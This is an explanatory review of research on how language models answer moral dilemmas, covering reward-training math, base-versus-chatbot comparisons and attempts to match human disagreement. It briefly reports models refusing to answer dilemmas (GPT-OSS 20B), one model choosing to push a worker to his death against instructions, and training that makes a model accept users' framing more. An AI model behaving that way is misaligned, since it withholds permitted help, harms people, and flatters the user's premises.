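One model's answers are about as far from the crowd's as one person's are. Pooling the answers of ten people removes most of that gap, because some people lean one way and some the other. Pooling the answers of ten models removes little of it, so the models must often differ from the crowd in the same direction. The difference between one respondent and many therefore explains why a single model's answers bunch together, but not why the pooled answers of several models do.

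Pooling works somewhat better on the kidney dilemmas. At a temperature of 1, the eight original models in that study all preferred the same patient in nine of the 14 pairs. The five pairs that divided them all involved a difference in the number of dependents. On average, each model went against its own majority choice about 3% of the time. When the models' answers are pooled, about 9% go against the pool's majority, compared with 17% for people. Pooling therefore recovers part of the human spread, but only where the models disagree with one another.

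Models from different companies disagree fairly often. The four that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested on forum posts gave different verdicts about 29% of the time. But a panel of models would resemble a crowd only if the models disagreed about the same cases as people do, and in similar proportions.

### When a compromise is on offer

How closely answers bunch together also depends on the options offered. A question with two answers forces everyone to one side, including those who would prefer something in between. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 dilemmas. About half came from film plots, and the rest were situations an AI system might face at work. One new option was a compromise that kept an important aim from each side. The other reframed the problem, for example by bringing in a new principle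 or someone the original options had ignored. Five people and 15 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered each dilemma.

The new options considerably changed what both people and models chose. People chose the compromise most often, about 36% of the time. People had written the new options for 164 of the dilemmas and GPT-5 had written them for the other 143, and who wrote them greatly affected the models' choices. The table shows how often respondents chose either of the new options.

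| Who answered | New options written by people | New options written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 62% |
| Average of the 15 models | 41% | 82% |

Across all 307 dilemmas, people chose a new option 61% of the time and the models 60%. These averages are close because two large differences cancel out.

All 15 models, from six families, chose the new options more often when GPT-5 had written them, by 14 to 52 percentage points. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain some of the increase, though people's answers hardly differed between the sets. The result suggests that models from different companies share preferences, perhaps about wording, that people don't have, so a panel of such models would have them too.

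Choi and colleagues report that people and models agreed more about the new options than about the original ones. When most people chose a new option, the models also chose one 69% of the time in the film dilemmas and 65% in the AI dilemmas. When people preferred an original option, the models did so only about 50% of the time.

Much of this difference comes from how often the models chose the new options. A model that picked a new option 60% of the time, regardless of what people thought, would agree with people in 60% of the first kind of case and 40% of the second. The actual figures are only about 5 to 10 points higher. The study also compares agreement only among the four-option questions, so it doesn't show that models agree with people more when offered a compromise than when given only two options.

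The instructions probably encouraged compromise as well. The researchers asked the models to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict. When they tried neutral instructions with 12 of the models, the share of new options fell from 58% to 49% on average. Most models ran at a temperature of 0, and the researchers took the majority answer over five wordings, so the study can't show how much a single model's answers would vary on one dilemma.

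Still, although the models are willing to compromise, they almost never flipped a coin in the kidney study. Flipping a coin is a way of not deciding, which the models seem to avoid much more than they avoid deciding on a compromise.

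## How training can turn a mild leaning into a firm answer

Chatbots' moral judgments often differ from people's in the same direction, even when the chatbots come from different companies, and their developers train them in similar ways. One common step, training with rewards, can make answers much more lopsided even if nobody intends it. The mathematics of that step is well understood, but there is much less evidence about how much it explains chatbots' moral judgments. Several other explanations fit some of the same results.

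### What a reward does to a 60/40 split

Developers usually begin by showing raters pairs of replies to the same prompt and asking which is better. They train a second model, called a reward model, to turn these preferences into a score for any reply. Then they adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. If the score were all that counted, the chatbot could end up writing strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's original probabilities. In its standard form, the training maximizes

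average reward − β × distance from the base model

The number β sets how much the penalty counts. The distance is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the answers the tuned model gives, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. It is zero if tuning hasn't changed the probabilities.

The probabilities that maximize this quantity follow a simple formula:

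tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The formula is much older than chatbots. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through statistical physics, where it is called the Boltzmann distribution, and control theory. The paper notes that researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it.

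With only two answers, it takes a few lines to see where the formula comes from. Suppose the base model chooses option A 60% of the time and option B 40% of the time, and A earns a higher reward by an amount g. Let p be the tuned model's probability of choosing A. Raising p a little increases the average reward at a rate of g, and increases the penalty at a rate of β × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(0.6/0.4)]. At the best value of p, the two rates are equal:

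ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(0.6/0.4) + g/β

The reward therefore multiplies the odds of choosing A by exp(g/β). (*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the derivation for any number of answers.) A 60/40 split means odds of 1.5 to 1. If g/β is 1, the odds become 1.5 × 2.72, or about 4 to 1, and the model chooses A 80% of the time. If g/β is 3, they become 1.5 × 20.1, or about 30 to 1, and it chooses A 97% of the time.

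The penalty stops the split at 80/20 in the first case. If β is 1 and the rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, staying at 60/40 scores 0.60. Moving to 80/20 gives an average reward of 0.80 and a penalty of 0.09, for a total of 0.71. Always choosing A gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.51, for a total of 0.49.

| Base model's share for A | g/β = 0 | g/β = 1 | g/β = 2 | g/β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
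| 60% | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| 40% | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |

In the last column, the reward gap is large enough to produce a firm preference for A whether the base model leaned towards A, towards B or neither way.

The reward gap doesn't have to be large, because β is often small. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. With a β of 0.001, their example of a weak penalty, a reward gap of only 0.01 would turn a 60/40 split into more than 99.99% for one answer.

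### How divided raters can produce a one-sided model

The same arithmetic applies to disagreement among the raters. Reward models are commonly built on the assumption that the probability of a rater preferring A is 1/(1 + exp(−g)), where g is again the reward gap. If 60% of raters prefer A, the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a β of 1, a base model that also splits 60/40 would end up at 69/31. With a β of 0.1, it would end up at 99/1, and even a base model that leaned 60/40 towards B would choose A 97% of the time. A model can therefore give the answer preferred by a modest majority of raters almost every time, even when every step of training works as designed.

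Some of that majority may not reflect a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that when raters are unsure but have to give a rating, it may reveal nothing about their values. In the kidney experiment by McElfresh and colleagues, people who had the option to flip a coin chose it in 30% of their answers. A rater without that option has to pick a patient, and the reward model treats that pick like any other.

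But if the two options earn the same reward, training leaves the split at 60/40, however small β is. So the formula by itself predicts no sharpening for a dilemma that raters regard as a toss-up.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues, in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), argue that rewards are seldom equal in this way, because people like text that sounds familiar. They call this typicality bias, and write the reward as

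reward = true quality + α × ln(base probability)

where α measures how much raters favor typical text. Putting this into the formula for two answers of equal true quality gives

tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β)

An exponent above 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and 60/40 becomes 69/31, as it does at a temperature of 0.5. Unlike a reward for a particular option, this sharpening always favors whatever the base model already favored. If two base models lean even slightly in opposite directions, it could explain how the trained models can be equally consistent and still disagree, as when GPT-4o always gave the kidney to the 18-year-old and Gemini 2.0 Flash nearly always gave it to the 32-year-old.

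Zhang and colleagues checked for this bias among raters using a published collection of replies scored separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and calculated how probable each reply was according to two base models. More probable replies tended to get higher helpfulness scores. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, both clearly above zero.

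Equally correct replies can still differ in quality. A clumsy or confusing reply is both improbable and less helpful, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. Part of the measured α may therefore be a reasonable dislike of bad writing. Putting 0.57 into the formula with some developer's β to calculate a choice share would also be a mistake, because the estimate is in the units of one rating scale and uses the average probability per token instead of the probability of the whole reply. The test also didn't use moral dilemmas, and "give it to Patient A" is hardly a more familiar phrase than "give it to Patient B".

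### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the result of perfect training, which real training only approximates. It also assumes that the penalty is present, but some developers remove it by setting β to 0. The ideal result then puts all the probability on the answer with the highest reward, as *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) explains. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with any β above 0, every answer that the base model might give keeps some probability. In practice, that probability can be too small to notice, since an answer with a probability of one in a thousand will probably never appear in 60 or 100 trials.

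A more serious simplification is ignoring that rewards apply to whole replies, not just verdicts. A rater who compares two long answers about a dying patient may prefer the kinder or better organized one and barely notice the verdict. Probably no rater ever saw the dilemma that a researcher later uses, so the reward gap between, say, pulling the lever and leaving it alone is extrapolated from other prompts and can't be looked up.

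Most chatbots learn to imitate sample conversations before they are trained with rewards, and that stage can change the split. The starting point is therefore usually the model after this stage, not the base model. In a reasoning model, the formula applies to the reasoning and the verdict together. If two styles of argument tend to lead to different verdicts, a small difference in reward between them could change the verdict a great deal.

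### Less variety after post-training

Most comparisons of models before and after post-training concern writing and factual questions. They fairly consistently show that training on preferences reduces variety, which researchers call mode collapse. Zhang and colleagues found less varied output after post-training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training models to imitate sample conversations preserved the variety of their answers, and training on preferences then reduced it. After the preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in a set about common misconceptions got answers with the same meaning every time they were asked.

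A factual question calls for one firm meaning, so that last figure isn't a defect in itself. The relevant point for moral dilemmas is that the narrowing happened in training rather than in how the software picks words.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training a model to imitate text could increase or reduce the variety of its output, bringing it closer to the variety in the text. Some models started out more varied than the text they were supposed to match. The paper describes preference training as reducing variety. Training with rewards is therefore likely to narrow a model's output, but this isn't true of all further training.

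*Is the Judge Its Twin?* also reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Similarly, on moral questions, a model's ratings of two options may stay about as far apart as before while its choices between them become much more one-sided. That would resemble the decisive models in Huang's experiments, but this is only an analogy because Huang did not compare models before and after training.

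Reasoning before answering seems to have a separate effect. The two open models that Huang examined became about twice as decisive when they reasoned first, even though each used the same underlying model in both settings. One possible cause is that reasoning adds up several weak considerations. If a model generates nine independent considerations, each with a 60% chance of favoring option A, most of them will favor A 73% of the time.

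Thinking step by step has a different effect on creative writing, where it can make output more varied. Zhang and colleagues scored variety from 0 to 100 and found that asking models to think first, rather than asking directly, raised the average from 30.0 to 39.9 for jokes, but only from 11.4 to 12.2 for poems and from 22.2 to 23.2 for stories. Thinking can lead a model to a different joke, but a dilemma has only a few possible verdicts. A short instruction to think step by step may also have less effect than the long reasoning that recent models have learned to produce.

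An older study found a pattern consistent with post-training sharpening models' moral leanings. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models hundreds of clear-cut scenarios and hundreds of ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Most models were uncertain in the ambiguous cases, but a few large commercial ones had clear preferences and tended to agree with each other. Commercial developers had probably done more reward-based training than most others by then. But their models were also larger, and some of the smaller models' uncertainty came from changing their answers when the wording changed, which may reflect confusion rather than doubt about what is right.

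### Llama before and after it became a chatbot

The most direct evidence about moral answers is the fourth study in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, by Cheung, Maier and Lieder. Their earlier studies had found that chatbots favored inaction and the word "no". To find the source of these biases, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's chatbot version, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on people's answers in psychology experiments.

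Only the chatbot version had strong omission and yes-no biases, Dolan reports. The base model and Centaur had neither.

Centaur makes the comparison more convincing. A base model isn't trained to answer questions, so it could show no bias just because it answers almost at random. Centaur was trained further to answer the kind of question psychologists ask, and it still didn't share the chatbot's biases. So further training doesn't automatically produce them, and whether it does seems to depend on what the model is trained to do.

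The result also says something about the kind of sharpening involved. Typicality bias magnifies a leaning that the base model already has. If the base model says yes and no equally often, raising both probabilities to a higher power changes nothing. A strong pull towards "no" that appears only in the chatbot therefore suggests that post-training rewarded "no", or something that usually comes with it. (The base model could still have had a slight bias, too small for the study to detect, which the training then magnified.)

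Maier told PsyPost that the biases came from training the model towards what the company and its users considered good behavior. Raters could easily miss the problem, because one who approves of a thoughtful reply against leaving a meeting to help a roommate may never see the equally thoughtful reply against staying. 404 Media quotes the researchers as writing that the intuitions of lay people and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

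Cheung and colleagues claim only some evidence that this kind of training induces the biases. All three models belong to one family, and other companies' training may have different effects. In Huang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strong bias towards "no", while GPT-5.6-Luna had almost none with the standard wording. Comparing Meta's chatbot with the base model also doesn't show which stage of training was responsible, because the two differ in everything Meta did after the first training.

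The study also tested for only two biases, not for lopsided answers in general. A chatbot could stop favouring "no" and still choose the same patient every time. A direct test of sharpening would take dilemmas on which a base model's answers split about 60/40 and track the split through each stage of post-training. This would be easiest with an open model whose developer has published the intermediate versions.

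### Confidence, training text or harm avoidance

Researchers often give three other explanations. Takemoto suggested that training rewards confident answers. Others point to the training text, in which some views, especially Western ones, are far more common than others. A third possibility is that developers train chatbots to be helpful and avoid harm, and that this carries over to dilemmas. All three may be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about what changes when a base model becomes a chatbot.

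| Explanation | Change from base model to chatbot | Options that gain |
|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer typical text | Answers become more lopsided | Whatever the base model favored |
| Raters prefer confident answers | Undecided answers disappear | Any clear verdict |
| The training text favors some views | Little change, since the base model has the leaning already | Views common in the text |
| Developers train against harm | Large changes, including reversals | Options that avoid causing harm directly |

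#### Rewards for confidence

Takemoto's idea is plausible, since a reply that commits itself may well seem more useful than one that doesn't, but it explains less than it appears to. Suppose a base model answers A 36% of the time, B 24% of the time and "I can't decide" 40% of the time. If raters reward any clear verdict equally, and the reward divided by β is 2, the formula gives new shares of 55% for A, 37% for B and 8% for "I can't decide".

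The chatbot is now undecided much less often, but its choices between A and B still split 60/40. A reward for sounding sure could therefore explain why models rarely choose to flip a coin when deciding who gets a kidney. It wouldn't explain why they choose the same patient every time, unless something else rewards choosing that patient. Raters judge which of two replies is better, not how consistent the chatbot's answers are, so they don't directly reward consistency.

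Takemoto offered this as a conjecture, and the later comparisons of base models and chatbots don't test it on moral dilemmas. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave chatbots a forum post with no instructions, 21% of the replies contained no clear verdict. That is evidence against a strong version of the conjecture, in which training teaches models to commit themselves whenever possible. Perhaps raters reward a firm answer only when the user has asked for one.

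#### Whose views the training text contains

A base model learns to match the proportions in its training text. If 60% of the relevant passages favor option A, the best prediction gives A a probability of about 0.6. Text that over-represents some groups can therefore shift a model towards their views, and if 95% of it favors A, the base model will already strongly favor A. But imbalanced text doesn't turn a 60/40 division among writers into 98/2, so that change must have another cause.

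The largest study of whose views models reproduce covers 48 countries. Zewail, Atari and colleagues compared survey answers from 90,802 people with estimates from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, according to Dolan (2026) in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. The survey measured six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers asked the models how the average person in each country would answer, and repeated every question ten times.

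The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in non-Western ones such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. A further survey of 4,666 people in nine countries showed that asking in local languages didn't remove the problem. A different questionnaire, used in 63 countries, gave similar results.

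These results only partly support the training-text explanation. Atari suggested that the models may be more accurate for countries with a freer press, which would make sense if the errors came from a shortage of good text. But the models also got Western countries wrong, and their training data should have included plenty of text about those. The models exaggerated the difference between Americans and Nigerians, which looks more like a stereotype. If the only problem were a shortage of text about non-Western countries, the models would describe Americans accurately and perhaps describe Nigerians as if they were Americans.

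The study also asked the models to predict other people's answers rather than give their own. A chatbot could give moderate or one-sided advice however well it predicts Moroccans' values. The study tested only finished models, so it can't separate the effects of the training data from those of the later work to make the models suitable as chatbots. Atari thinks both probably contribute.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, did ask models for their own judgments. In the study, 21 models rated 116 one-sentence descriptions of bad or odd behavior from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one, a teenager laughs at an amputee on the subway. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly the company is doing. The human ratings came from an earlier survey of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

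On average, the models judged cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more harshly than Americans did. They judged disloyalty, disrespect for authority and violations of sanctity more leniently, with the largest difference for disloyalty. Most models gave a rating close to 0 for merely unconventional behavior, such as insisting on using an old rotary phone.

Two of the findings are hard to explain by training text alone. Models from the same company tended to resemble one another, even though the big companies all get much of their training text from the public internet. For almost every company, the larger, more capable models were also further from the American average than the smaller ones. If models simply absorbed the majority view from their text, the more capable models should be closer to that view.

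Kirgis considers post-training a likely source of the clustering by company, but says the study can't determine where in training the differences arise. Companies also filter and select their training text differently, so the text could also explain why models from the same company resemble each other. Kirgis also suggests that models may be lenient about disloyalty because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately train for. The employee who jokes about the company, for example, is disloyal but may be telling the truth. Nobody has tested that idea yet. A first test could compare how models judge loyal lies with how they judge loyal acts that involve no lie.

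#### Training to be helpful and harmless

Marraffini and colleagues note that developers commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and that these aims can conflict in a dilemma. Training models to be harmless could explain why nearly all those in the study rejected statements such as the one about torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb. Training them to be helpful might explain the generosity Cheung and colleagues found in collective action problems.

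In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) examined harm avoidance in more detail. They wrote 90 dilemmas, including trolley cases, medical choices, overcrowded lifeboats and choices between humans, animals and robots. They gave these to ten small and medium-sized chatbots, including Gemma 4 26B, GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 3.1 8B. The model received no guidance in half of the tests and a ranked list of moral rules to follow strictly in the rest. One list put reducing the number of humans harmed first, while another ranked a ban on directly harming a human above that goal.

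Without guidance, nine of the ten models gave answers that fit the lists headed by the ban on direct harm better than the lists headed by minimizing total harm. Singh and colleagues conclude that chatbots avoid direct harm by default. But the lists contain different kinds and numbers of rules, and the researchers say that scores on different lists aren't comparable. A ban on direct harm may simply be easier to satisfy than an instruction to minimize harm. The one exception, Llama 3.1 8B, adds to the doubt, because Lee and colleagues found that it often recommended inaction.

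The results for individual dilemmas are stronger. All ten models pulled the trolley lever in more than 90% of runs. In the footbridge case, nine declined to push in more than half of runs, even when they were instructed to rank saving the most humans first. They were also reluctant to throw someone out of a lifeboat, and most let five patients die rather than kill a healthy person for the organs.

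Singh and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which gives low rewards to replies that sound harmful. That would fit the formula. If training lowers the reward for every reply that describes pushing a man to his death, a small β could make "don't push" almost certain, however much weight the base model gave to the number of lives saved. It would also explain why an explicit instruction to save the most people made so little difference.

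They did not test any base models, so the role of safety training is an inference. People are also much less willing to push someone than to pull the lever, and a base model could have learned that distinction from what people write. The failure of a written instruction to change the answer is more suggestive, because imitating people doesn't obviously predict it. But small models also fail to follow instructions for more ordinary reasons. Command-R 7B was told to put humans before robots, yet it chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four robots, arguing that the robots could help rescue people later. A strong aversion to direct harm would have prevented that answer.

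Singh and colleagues counted a refusal as a decision to do nothing, which seems fair if the trolley is already moving. This also affects the results for one model, GPT-OSS 20B, which refused 19% of the time overall and 29% in medical cases. Some of its apparent preference for inaction was therefore reluctance to discuss the subject. The other nine models refused less than 3% of the time.

Safety training doesn't lead every model to the same verdict, either. In Himmelreich's tests, o3-mini favored pushing the man off the footbridge 71% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash strongly supported the sacrifice in Huang's Rwanda story. Both are commercial chatbots whose developers train them to avoid harm. If that training is the main cause of the aversion in the smaller models, its effect on a dilemma must depend on whether the model treats pushing as causing one death or as preventing five.

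## Attempts to bring model answers closer to the human spread

If rewarding preferred replies makes a chatbot's answers more lopsided, training it on choices people have made might spread the answers out again. Some researchers have tried this with kidney dilemmas, while others have left the model unchanged and put people's values into the prompt. Both methods brought the answers closer to human ones, but neither experiment shows that the improvement would carry over to a new kind of case.

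### Training on people's kidney choices

After finding that models rarely chose the less popular kidney patient, Dickerson and colleagues gave four smaller open models further training, or fine-tuning. A language model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every number. The researchers used low-rank fine-tuning, which keeps the grids fixed and adds a correction to each, made by multiplying a tall, thin grid by a short, wide one. With their setting, a rank of 32, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 grid requires learning about 262,000 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

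The examples came from 132 people in the research by McElfresh and colleagues. Each person judged 40 pairs of patients who varied in age, drinking and number of dependents. The models trained on everyone's first 30 decisions, 3,960 in all, and then predicted each person's last ten. The researchers did this once with forced choices and once with data that included a coin-flip option. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

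| Model | Forced choice, before → after | With coin flip, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% → 69% | 41% → 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% → 74% | 46% → 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% → 77% | 45% → 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% → 72% | 41% → 56% |
| Small neural network trained only on these data | 77% | 67% |

Before training, the models scored little better on the forced choices than the 50% expected from guessing. After training, they more often chose the patient who drank less or had more dependents, as people do.

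Accuracy is a poor measure of spread, however, because the most one-sided model can get the best score. Suppose 70% of people choose Patient A. A model that always answers A will be right 70% of the time, while one that reproduces the 70/30 split at random will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Learning to predict people's choices pushes a model's probabilities towards the human shares, so the spread may well have improved too, but these figures don't measure it. Each person also saw a different random series of pairs, so no pair had many human answers to compare with the model's.

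Before training, none of the four models flipped a coin. Afterwards, all of them did so fairly often. But more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where people did. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models learned to express indecision without learning when people are undecided.

That judgment may be slightly too harsh, because the prompts described the patients but not the person choosing, and some people probably flip coins much more readily than others. Even so, the result is weak. If people flip a coin in 30% of their answers, as they did in an earlier experiment by McElfresh and colleagues, then 70% of the flips from a model that flipped at random would be in cases where the person didn't flip. The trained models may have done little better.

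### Giving the model people's values

Russo and colleagues tried to reduce the gap they had found between models and forum users by changing only the prompt. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, assumes that people reach different verdicts partly because they give weight to different values.

The researchers first counted how often commenters cited each of the study's 60 values across all the dilemmas. They then estimated separate frequencies for each topic using a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of shares that add up to 1. A setting called α controls how far a topic can depart from the overall frequencies, and they set it to 10, which allowed moderate differences.

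The method draws a short profile at random from the topic's frequencies. A profile for a family dispute might be honesty 0.5, care 0.3 and autonomy 0.2. The method then prompts the model to judge the dilemma using that profile and explain its verdict. It repeats this with a new profile each time until there are as many model verdicts as human ones.

Russo and colleagues report that the average gap between human and model verdicts fell from 22 percentage points to 8, a 64.3% improvement over their panel of ten models, which had previously come closest to people. On the dilemmas that divided people most, the gap fell from 31 points to 5.

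The reported gain in value diversity was smaller, at 13.1% relative to the models' ordinary answers. Normalized entropy rose from 0.46 to 0.52, a little over half the way to the human figure. The ten most common values fell from 81.6% of mentions to 51.3%, still well above the human share. Some of this gain is automatic, since the prompt specifies which values to use.

The improvement in verdicts is more impressive because the profiles contained no verdicts. Their detail also seems to matter, since profiles built from six broad moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, brought the answers no closer to people's.

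The 5-point gap is surprisingly small. When people split evenly, a model with exactly the right probabilities that answered 32 times would still typically miss the human share by about 7 points by chance. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Both methods depend on human answers to dilemmas like those in the test. The kidney models had already been given 30 decisions by each person whose choices they were predicting, about patients described in the same way. The value frequencies came from comments on the same dilemmas that Russo and colleagues used to test the method, so it was not tested on new ones. That overlap probably improved the results only a little, because each topic pools the reasons from many dilemmas.

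Neither experiment shows what would happen with a ventilator shortage, or with a family dispute in a country where people cite different values. Centaur is a discouraging precedent because it still misjudged the altered scenarios after extra training on human answers. Collecting new human answers for each kind of case would help, but once people have judged a case, a chatbot could simply report how they split.

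### Rewarding a model for its own arguments

Another approach is to train a model to argue better. This requires no human verdicts, and it should improve the model's judgments if good judgment depends on good reasoning. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with a small version of Gemma 4.

A larger model extracted 156 dilemmas from classic novels, including *Les Misérables*. A logic program checked the formal version of each dilemma to confirm that a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The small model then argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, compared every pair for quality of argument, and received a reward for the answers that won. It made each comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time,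 to reduce the effect of order.

The table shows how the model did on other researchers' tests before and after this training.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sided with the narrator in both versions of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
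| Picked the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After the training, the model was more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but it also accepted more of the user's premises. For example, if someone asks how to get a selfish brother to apologize, a model that accepts the framing will give advice on the apology without asking whether the brother was selfish. The increase was small by the model's own scoring, but a larger model's scores for the same answers also showed an increase, of 4.3 points. The model's tendency to side with whoever tells the story hardly changed.

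De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will base them on the most readily available premises, which are usually the user's. They did not test this directly, but it is consistent with another of their results. When they put four worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model, changing the order changed its verdict only 2.1% of the time, and it accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts.

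The training also led the model to use "must" and "should" more and make fewer concessions, whichever ethical perspective it was arguing from. Despite its new consistency elsewhere, the model became less consistent when comparing pairs of arguments written by people. Its preference depended on their order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9%.

The experiment used one small model, trained once in each setup, and no people judged its arguments. Two variants of the training gave the same pattern, which makes a chance result less likely. The reward did not account for how people split, and the model's verdicts on ambiguous cases became firmer, the opposite of what the other two methods were meant to achieve. The experiment also shows that a model can get better at giving the same answer when the options swap places, a common test of moral judgment, without judging any better.

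### Should a model match people's disagreement?

These attempts assume that the human spread is a good target, which is disputed. Dickerson and colleagues argue that a model that always returns one option hides reasonable disagreement and makes that option look authoritative, so people find it harder to contest. They recommend that systems used in ethically sensitive decisions show several plausible recommendations and how often each would be favored. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, add that training a model towards an average preference treats informative human variation as noise. They also warn of unfairness when many decision-makers rely on the same system.

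The argument against matching the human spread is that it reflects mistakes and prejudice as well as reasonable disagreement. In the Moral Machine experiment, for example, people preferred to save those of high status. Some of the spread in the kidney studies came from people changing their answers. On this view, an adviser should work out the best answer, give it every time, and say how confident it is.

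Copying the split in human answers can make advice worse on average. Suppose either A or B is correct, and the evidence gives A a 60% chance. An adviser that always recommends A will be right 60% of the time, while one that recommends A to 60% of people and B to the rest will be right 52% of the time.

But the calculation leaves out how many people get the same advice. If 1,000 people ask and the adviser always says A, there is a 40% chance that all 1,000 get bad advice. With the mixed strategy, at least 400 get good advice whichever answer is right. Someone who worries most about everyone making the same mistake could reasonably accept lower accuracy on average to avoid it.

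It also assumes that one answer is correct. If people disagree because they weigh youth and family differently, and neither group is mistaken, there may be no error to reduce. The objection to a one-sided model is then that it favors one reasonable set of values over another without disclosure. The dispute therefore depends partly on which disagreements are reasonable, which can't be determined from a table of choice shares.

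Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models stories about two patients who needed a kidney, one of whom had drunk heavily, used drugs, smoked or eaten badly. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated that patient's responsibility for the behavior at 4.42 on average, and the models at 4.43. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient. The models usually preferred to decide at random, with the explanation that deciding on the basis of behavior would be unfair. Reasoning before answering did not bring the models closer to people and, if anything, strengthened that preference.

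The models failed if the standard is the human answer. But the view that doctors shouldn't ration care according to blame is respectable, and training the models to match people would remove it from their answers.

The result also complicates the earlier finding that models almost never flip a coin and usually choose the lighter drinker. In the newer study's stories, one patient explicitly got the kidney because of the other's behavior, and the questions were about fairness. This may have prompted the models to object, though differences between the models could also be responsible. Choosing a lottery doesn't necessarily mean a model is unsure. Hosseini and colleagues note that individual models often repeated their most common response, so a model could favor a lottery as consistently as others favored one patient.

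### One kidney question, three kinds of pluralism

Part of the dispute arises because people mean different things when they ask a model to reflect disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three meanings. Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable, means presenting all the reasonable answers. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a viewpoint someone specifies. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does.

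Take a choice between a 32-year-old with two dependent children and an 18-year-old with none, and suppose that 60% of people would choose the parent. (The share is invented.)

| Kind of pluralism | How the model would answer |
|---|---|
| Overton | Every reply gives the case for the parent, whose children would suffer, and the case for the 18-year-old, who has more life ahead |
| Steerable | It chooses the parent when told to put dependents first, and the 18-year-old when told to put youth first |
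| Distributional | In 100 separate conversations, it chooses the parent about 60 times and the 18-year-old about 40 times |

An Overton-pluralistic model might give the same balanced overview every time. Its answers would then have no spread, even though each one described the disagreement, so most of the tests in the kidney and forum studies could not detect this kind of pluralism. The main danger is false balance, in which a fringe view gets as much room as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. Developers can also train models directly to give such overviews, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that works with a single small model.

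Steering suits people who already know which values they want to apply. Some effect is easy to get. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports that models shifted their priorities towards a value or a person's perspective when prompted to. But the changed answer may not represent that value or perspective faithfully, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026), GPT-4o rated how well models' reasons reflected their assigned moral outlook, and deontology scored much lower than the others. Asking a model to take a whole group's viewpoint also risks stereotyping that group.

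A model used in place of a survey should give each answer as often as the population does. Ordinary post-training seems to make models worse at this. Sorensen and colleagues compared the spread of models' answers to opinion questions with the spread of Americans' answers, using a distance that is 0 when the two are identical. The distance was 0.36 for the base version of Gemma 7B and 0.52 for the chatbot version, and the other model families mostly showed the same pattern.

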